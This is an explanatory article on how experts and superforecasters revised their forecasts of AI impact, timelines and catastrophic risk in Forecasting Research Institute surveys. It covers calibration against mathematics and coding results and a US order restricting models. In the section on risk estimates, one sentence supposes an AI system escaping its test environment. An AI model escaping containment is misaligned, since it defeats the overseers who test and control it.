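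The experts disagreed widely, and each was also unsure. Murphy and colleagues combined everyone's forecasts and found that about half of the total variation came from uncertainty within each person's forecast and about half from differences between people. If the experts settled all their disagreements, about half of the variation would remain.

### Expected impact rose, especially among superforecasters

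In the first wave, panellists estimated how important AI would be by 2040 on a ten-level scale devised by the forecaster Nate Silver. Level 7 is a technology of the decade, such as credit cards, and level 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity. Agriculture is level 9 and the rise of humans is level 10. The Forecasting Research Institute repeated the question about nine months later, in April and May 2026. Its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* compares the answers of people who took part both times, including 264 experts and superforecasters.

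| Average expected level of AI's impact by 2040 | Summer 2025 | April–May 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 | +0.20 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 | +0.39 |
| Public | 7.18 | 7.25 | +0.07 |

An expert who moved 20 percentage points of probability from level 8 to level 9, and changed nothing else, would raise their average by 0.20. The superforecasters' shift was twice as large and halved the gap between them and the experts. The superforecasters may have reacted more strongly to the news, or seen the experts' earlier answers and moved towards them. The gap between the public and each group grew.

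About 74% of individuals stayed within one level of their first answer, while 15% rose by more than one level and 11% fell by more than one. Among 264 people, that would be about 40 large rises and 29 large falls. If large rises and falls were equally likely, a split at least that uneven would occur about one time in four. The higher averages therefore seem to come from many small changes rather than large changes by most people. The share of experts who considered "technology of the century" the most likely level grew from 38% to 53%.

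Someone could move from level 8 to level 9 by expecting AI to cure diseases or by expecting it to cause a disaster, so these results don't measure fear. Superforecasters' expectations of impact had risen the most, and in the same wave 70% of them expected AI's overall effect on the United States over the next 20 years to be positive, compared with 58% of experts and 42% of the public.

The superforecasters had also stopped predicting slower progress than the experts on some questions about AI's abilities. They expected AI to complete eight-hour software tasks with 80% success by 2028, two years earlier than the experts expected. In the 2022 tournament, their median date for an advanced AI system had been 14 years later than the experts'. In 2026 they gave 2047 for artificial general intelligence (AGI) and the experts gave 2050. The definitions differ, so the two gaps aren't directly comparable,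 but superforecasters now seem to expect advanced AI about as soon as experts do.

Those two dates are conditional on most panellists agreeing before 2100 that AGI exists. The institute asked for the probability of this, and then for the year in which it would happen if it does. The median expert gave 80% and 2050, which together imply about a 40% chance by 2050 (0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4). The overall chance would reach 50% only in the late 2050s.

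### What rapid progress would do to risk estimates

In May and June 2026, the median expert gave an AI-related global catastrophe by 2100 a 2% chance if AI progress up to 2030 is slow and a 10% chance if it is rapid. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) gives the experts' overall estimate as 5%. Someone who holds these three views and becomes certain of rapid progress should therefore double their overall estimate to 10%. If only the two scenarios were possible, someone who raised their probability of rapid progress from 30% to 80% should raise their estimate of catastrophe from 4.4% to 8.4%.

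Rapid progress here means that AI can match or surpass the best humans at both physical and mental tasks, so a success in mathematics meets only part of the definition. News can also affect risk estimates for reasons other than the speed of progress. Someone might raise their estimate above 10% if an AI system escaped its test environment, then lower it again if governments responded strongly.

Even in the rapid case, about half of the experts' 10% risk falls after 2050. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, optimists and pessimists agreed that faster progress leaves society less time to adapt. They disagreed about whether a catastrophe would kill at least 10% of humanity, because some expected smaller disasters to prompt protective measures first.

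The median expert also attributed about two thirds of all catastrophic risk this century to AI if AI progresses rapidly, and roughly 30% if it progresses slowly. Those who gave AI a large share argued that it was becoming involved in every route to disaster, so a catastrophe without AI would be hard to imagine. Others still thought the main non-AI dangers were substantial.

The Forecasting Research Institute would need to ask the same questions again to find out whether risk estimates have risen. Its next survey wave, in June and July, was about benefits. *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* reports that the median expert expected American life expectancy in 2100 to be 95 years with rapid AI progress and 85 with slow progress. In September, the institute still used the expert risk figures from May and June for comparison. Those figures predate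 the summer's AI incidents and the mathematical results that followed.

The AI experts in the 2022 tournament gave a median 12% chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100, while the panel's experts gave 5%. This comparison is a misleading measure of how opinion changed, because the two groups contain different people and the tournament recruited partly through organisations concerned with existential risk. It would also be surprising if four years of fast progress had reassured specialists that much.

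For the September figures, the institute took the median forecast of four leading AI models instead of surveying people. The median chance of an AI-caused catastrophe was 0.47% by 2030, 6% by 2050 and 12.3% by 2100. Panel experts had given 0.3%, 2% and 5%. The models' estimates for 2050 ranged from 1.5% to 7.5%. On the assumption that AI would improve faster over the next six months than each model had forecast, the median estimate for 2030 was 1.42 times as high.

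The institute argues that these forecasts should be taken seriously because an AI model matched superforecasters on the institute's forecasting benchmark in July 2026. That result supports the models' short-run forecasts, but nobody has tested either models or superforecasters over a period as long as the one their estimates for 2100 cover. The models were also trained on human writing that includes many earlier estimates of AI risk, so their higher figures are not independent evidence that the experts' estimates are too low.

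### Mathematics and programming outran the forecasts

The panel's forecasts of AI's abilities are easier to check. In August and September 2025, experts estimated the chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize Problems. These are seven math problems, each with a $1 million prize, and people had solved only one. A year later, OpenAI's model solved a second, the Navier–Stokes problem about the equations of fluid flow, as Scientific American reported.

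| Question | Median expert's forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| AI solves or helps to solve a Millennium Prize Problem | 10% chance by 2027, 20% by 2030 | Solved in September 2026 |
| Best score on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics | 75% by the end of 2030 | 94% by September 2026 |
| Best score on the hard section of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | 14% in 2026, 33% by the end of 2030 | At least 33% around the end of 2025 |
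| Longest software task AI completes with 80% success | 3.4 hours by the end of 2026 | 3.1 hours by 8 May 2026 |

An event with a 20% chance should happen one time in five, so the Millennium result alone would not show that the experts were badly calibrated. They also disagreed widely. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Wave 2* (2025) reports that a quarter of them gave the event at least a 50% chance of happening by 2030, and another quarter gave it 10% or less. The result supports a forecast of 50% over one of 10% by a factor of five.

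Panellists had to explain their forecasts, so their reasons can be checked too. Many who gave high probabilities cited the head of Google DeepMind, who had said in January 2025 that his company was close to solving a Millennium problem, later identified as Navier–Stokes. He expected it to take a year or a year and a half. These panellists were right about the problem and nearly right about the date, though a different company solved it first. Many who gave low probabilities thought that current kinds of AI could not produce the new ideas such a problem needs, an argument that now looks much weaker.

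Others gave low probabilities because the prize rules require a wait of at least two years after publication. But the panel's question required only a credible report from the Clay Mathematics Institute, which runs the competition, that AI had found a solution or that people had found one with substantial AI help. If the institute waits two years before saying anything, the question about 2027 could still resolve as "no", and the official score would favour the low forecasters even though AI solved the problem in 2026.

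On LiveCodeBench Pro, a model reached the score forecast for 2030 within a few weeks. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development* reports that GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed on 20 December 2025. A reader pointed out that the test had only 15 problems. The four best earlier models had each solved one, and together they had solved three different problems. GPT-5.2 solved five. That is still a clear improvement, but two or three problems account for much of the apparent jump.

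The software-task figures come from METR, which estimates the longest tasks that AI can finish reliably, measured by how long they take a human expert. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April 2026. Eighteen days later, METR published a result of three hours and six minutes for Anthropic's Mythos model. Eight hours is less than one and a half doublings beyond that, yet the median expert did not expect AI to manage eight-hour tasks until 2030. By October, Todd (2026) thought AI looked on track to reach six hours by the end of the year (*Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*).

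Todd, a panel member, had also been too cautious about mathematics, giving a 7% chance that a Millennium Prize Problem would be solved by the end of 2027. More than 1,000 AI researchers outside the panel did worse in a December 2024 survey, giving a median date of about 2054 for AI to solve an unsolved problem of this kind.

Todd suggests that one reason is that people extended progress in a straight line when it was closer to exponential. Suppose a score rises from 2% to 4% in a year. A straight line gives 6% the next year and 8% the year after, whereas repeated doubling gives 8% and 16%. The difference is small at first, which makes it easy to choose the wrong curve. Todd also says it was unclear in early 2025 whether a recent acceleration would last, so Todd often forecast results halfway between the faster and slower trends.

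### Early checks mostly catch forecasts that were too slow

Checking these forecasts now is biased toward finding underestimates. A forecast that AI will reach 75% on a test by the end of 2030 can turn out too low in 2026, but nobody can show that it was too high until 2031. A list of forecasts already proved wrong will therefore contain only underestimates, even if the panel overestimated progress on just as many other questions.

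Forecasts whose deadlines have passed give a fairer picture. Todd reports that most panellists expected 4% of work to be done with AI's help by the end of 2025, and that the true figure was 5.7%. But the institute had shown them a starting figure of 2% from an early version of a study. The revised version put it at 4.1%. Panellists who said 4% were forecasting a doubling from that 2%, so part of their error came from the question's background information.

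AI Digest, a website about AI's capabilities and risks, ran the survey of 421 forecasters that Epoch AI analysed. All the questions were about 2025. The forecasters were close on most benchmarks, but their forecasts of AI companies' revenue were far too low. They also underestimated the biological risk levels that AI would reach, yet they overestimated public concern about technology.

Their better results on benchmarks do not show that they understood AI better than the panel, because they forecast one year ahead, on different tests, and had chosen to take part in a survey about AI. The revenue errors were more consistent. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to earn a combined $90 billion a year by the end of 2026, and Todd reports that the companies passed $100 billion in July. But most forecasters had expected no large effect on employment or economic growth by now, and Todd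 agrees that they were right.

People who forecast AI's abilities accurately may still misjudge its dangers. Nardo (2026), in *Forecasting alpha is running out*, argues this from a well-known set of predictions, *What 2026 Looks Like*. Its technical forecasts, including the move from chatbots to agents, were largely accurate, but most of its political and cultural ones were not. Nardo thinks that politics and the economy will increasingly decide how AI turns out. Catastrophic risk depends on how governments and companies respond, so accurate benchmark forecasts show only part of the skill needed to estimate it.

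### When 23% was not a probability

In the panel's first wave, the institute described slow, moderate and rapid AI progress up to 2030. It asked what percentage of panellists would, at the end of 2030, choose each description as the best match. The average answer for rapid progress was 23%. Murphy and colleagues originally reported this as a 23% chance that the world would most closely resemble the rapid scenario. A reader objected that an expected share of votes is not the probability of an outcome.

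Suppose Ivan is certain that the evidence in 2030 will be mixed and that 23% of panellists will choose "rapid". Julia thinks there is a 23% chance of a change so dramatic that everyone will choose "rapid", and a 77% chance that nobody will. Both expect an average share of 23%, so both could give the same answer. The published figure can't distinguish between them, even though Ivan thinks there is no chance that most panellists will choose "rapid" and Julia thinks there is a 23% chance. The figure is closer to the chance that a randomly chosen panellist will choose "rapid" in 2030.

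One of the researchers replied that using panellists' later opinions let the institute reward accuracy on a question with no objective answer. That is a good reason to ask the question this way, but the answer is still a forecast of panellists' later opinions. By early December 2025, the institute had changed its report, which now states that the average expert expects 23% of panellists to choose the rapid scenario.

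The reader also complained that the slow scenario was not very slow. In it, AI can do roughly half of the freelance programming jobs that take a person about eight hours, and some household robots can make coffee and load a dishwasher. This was the lowest option, so anyone who expected less progress still had to choose it. But the original paper described the scenario as a plateau near current abilities. According to the researcher, some panellists thought AI had already reached the slow scenario, so people who chose the same description may have disagreed about how much progress it involved.

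The mistake matters for risk because conditional forecasts have to be weighted by real probabilities. Someone who treated the 23% as the chance of rapid progress, and gave the rest to slow progress, would calculate a 3.8% chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100, while the median expert's stated figure was 5%. This difference does not show that the experts were inconsistent, because the 23% is not the chance of rapid progress and the calculation leaves out moderate progress.

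### A government order that came too late to count

Experts and superforecasters in the wave on risk also forecast when the United States, Britain or the European Union would restrict an AI system's first public release on safety grounds. The median expert and the median superforecaster both gave a 50% chance of this happening by 2030. Two days after the survey closed on 10 June 2026, the US government issued an export-control order that suspended foreign nationals' access to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models.

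The Forecasting Research Institute decided that this did not count because Anthropic had already released both models. That was correct under the written criteria, but a reader who saw only "no government has restricted a release" would not learn that a government had just forced a company to withdraw its most advanced models.

Panellists who expected a restriction to come late had argued that governments usually regulate how people use a product and seldom stop its release. The June order fits that argument, since the government acted only once people were using the models. It fits less well with their other argument, that voluntary restraint by companies would make government action unnecessary. A forecaster could therefore get credit for correctly predicting "not yet" while misjudging how willing governments were to intervene.

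Relaxing the criteria afterwards would be worse, because each side could then count whichever cases supported it. It would be better to ask separate questions about restricting a release, restricting access after release and forcing a withdrawal. The institute said it would monitor the case of OpenAI's GPT-5.6. Lawfare reported in October that OpenAI had at first limited that model's release at the government's request, which also raises the question of whether a request counts as a restriction.

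### People who changed their minds in public

Some individuals have changed their views much more than the panel has on average. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, de Neufville (2026) drops an earlier view that language models could not compete with the best human forecasters. De Neufville had doubted that the models could produce new insights until they solved open mathematical problems. Their strong results in forecasting competitions also supported the new view.

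The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel announced a larger change of view in November 2026, in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*. Earlier in the year, he had thought superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. He now expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030, and cites the speed of progress in mathematics as a major reason. One might expect this kind of update from the panel's benchmark questions, since most forecasters had underestimated progress in mathematics the most.

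Others who looked at the same results still expect a longer wait. In a debate that Patel published two weeks later, Ege Erdil gave about a 20% chance that, before 2029, AI would rapidly improve itself until it was better than any human expert, and a median date of 2040 for full automation. That date is later than Patel expects, but ten years earlier than the median expert's date for AGI in the panel's spring survey, even though the panel's definition of AGI left out physical work.

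Public changes of mind are a poor guide to expert opinion overall, because people who have not changed their minds have less reason to write about it. These examples are also about what AI will be able to do and when, rather than how dangerous it will be. A person can come to expect those abilities many years sooner without changing their estimate of the risk, as AI researchers did between the 2022 and 2023 surveys.
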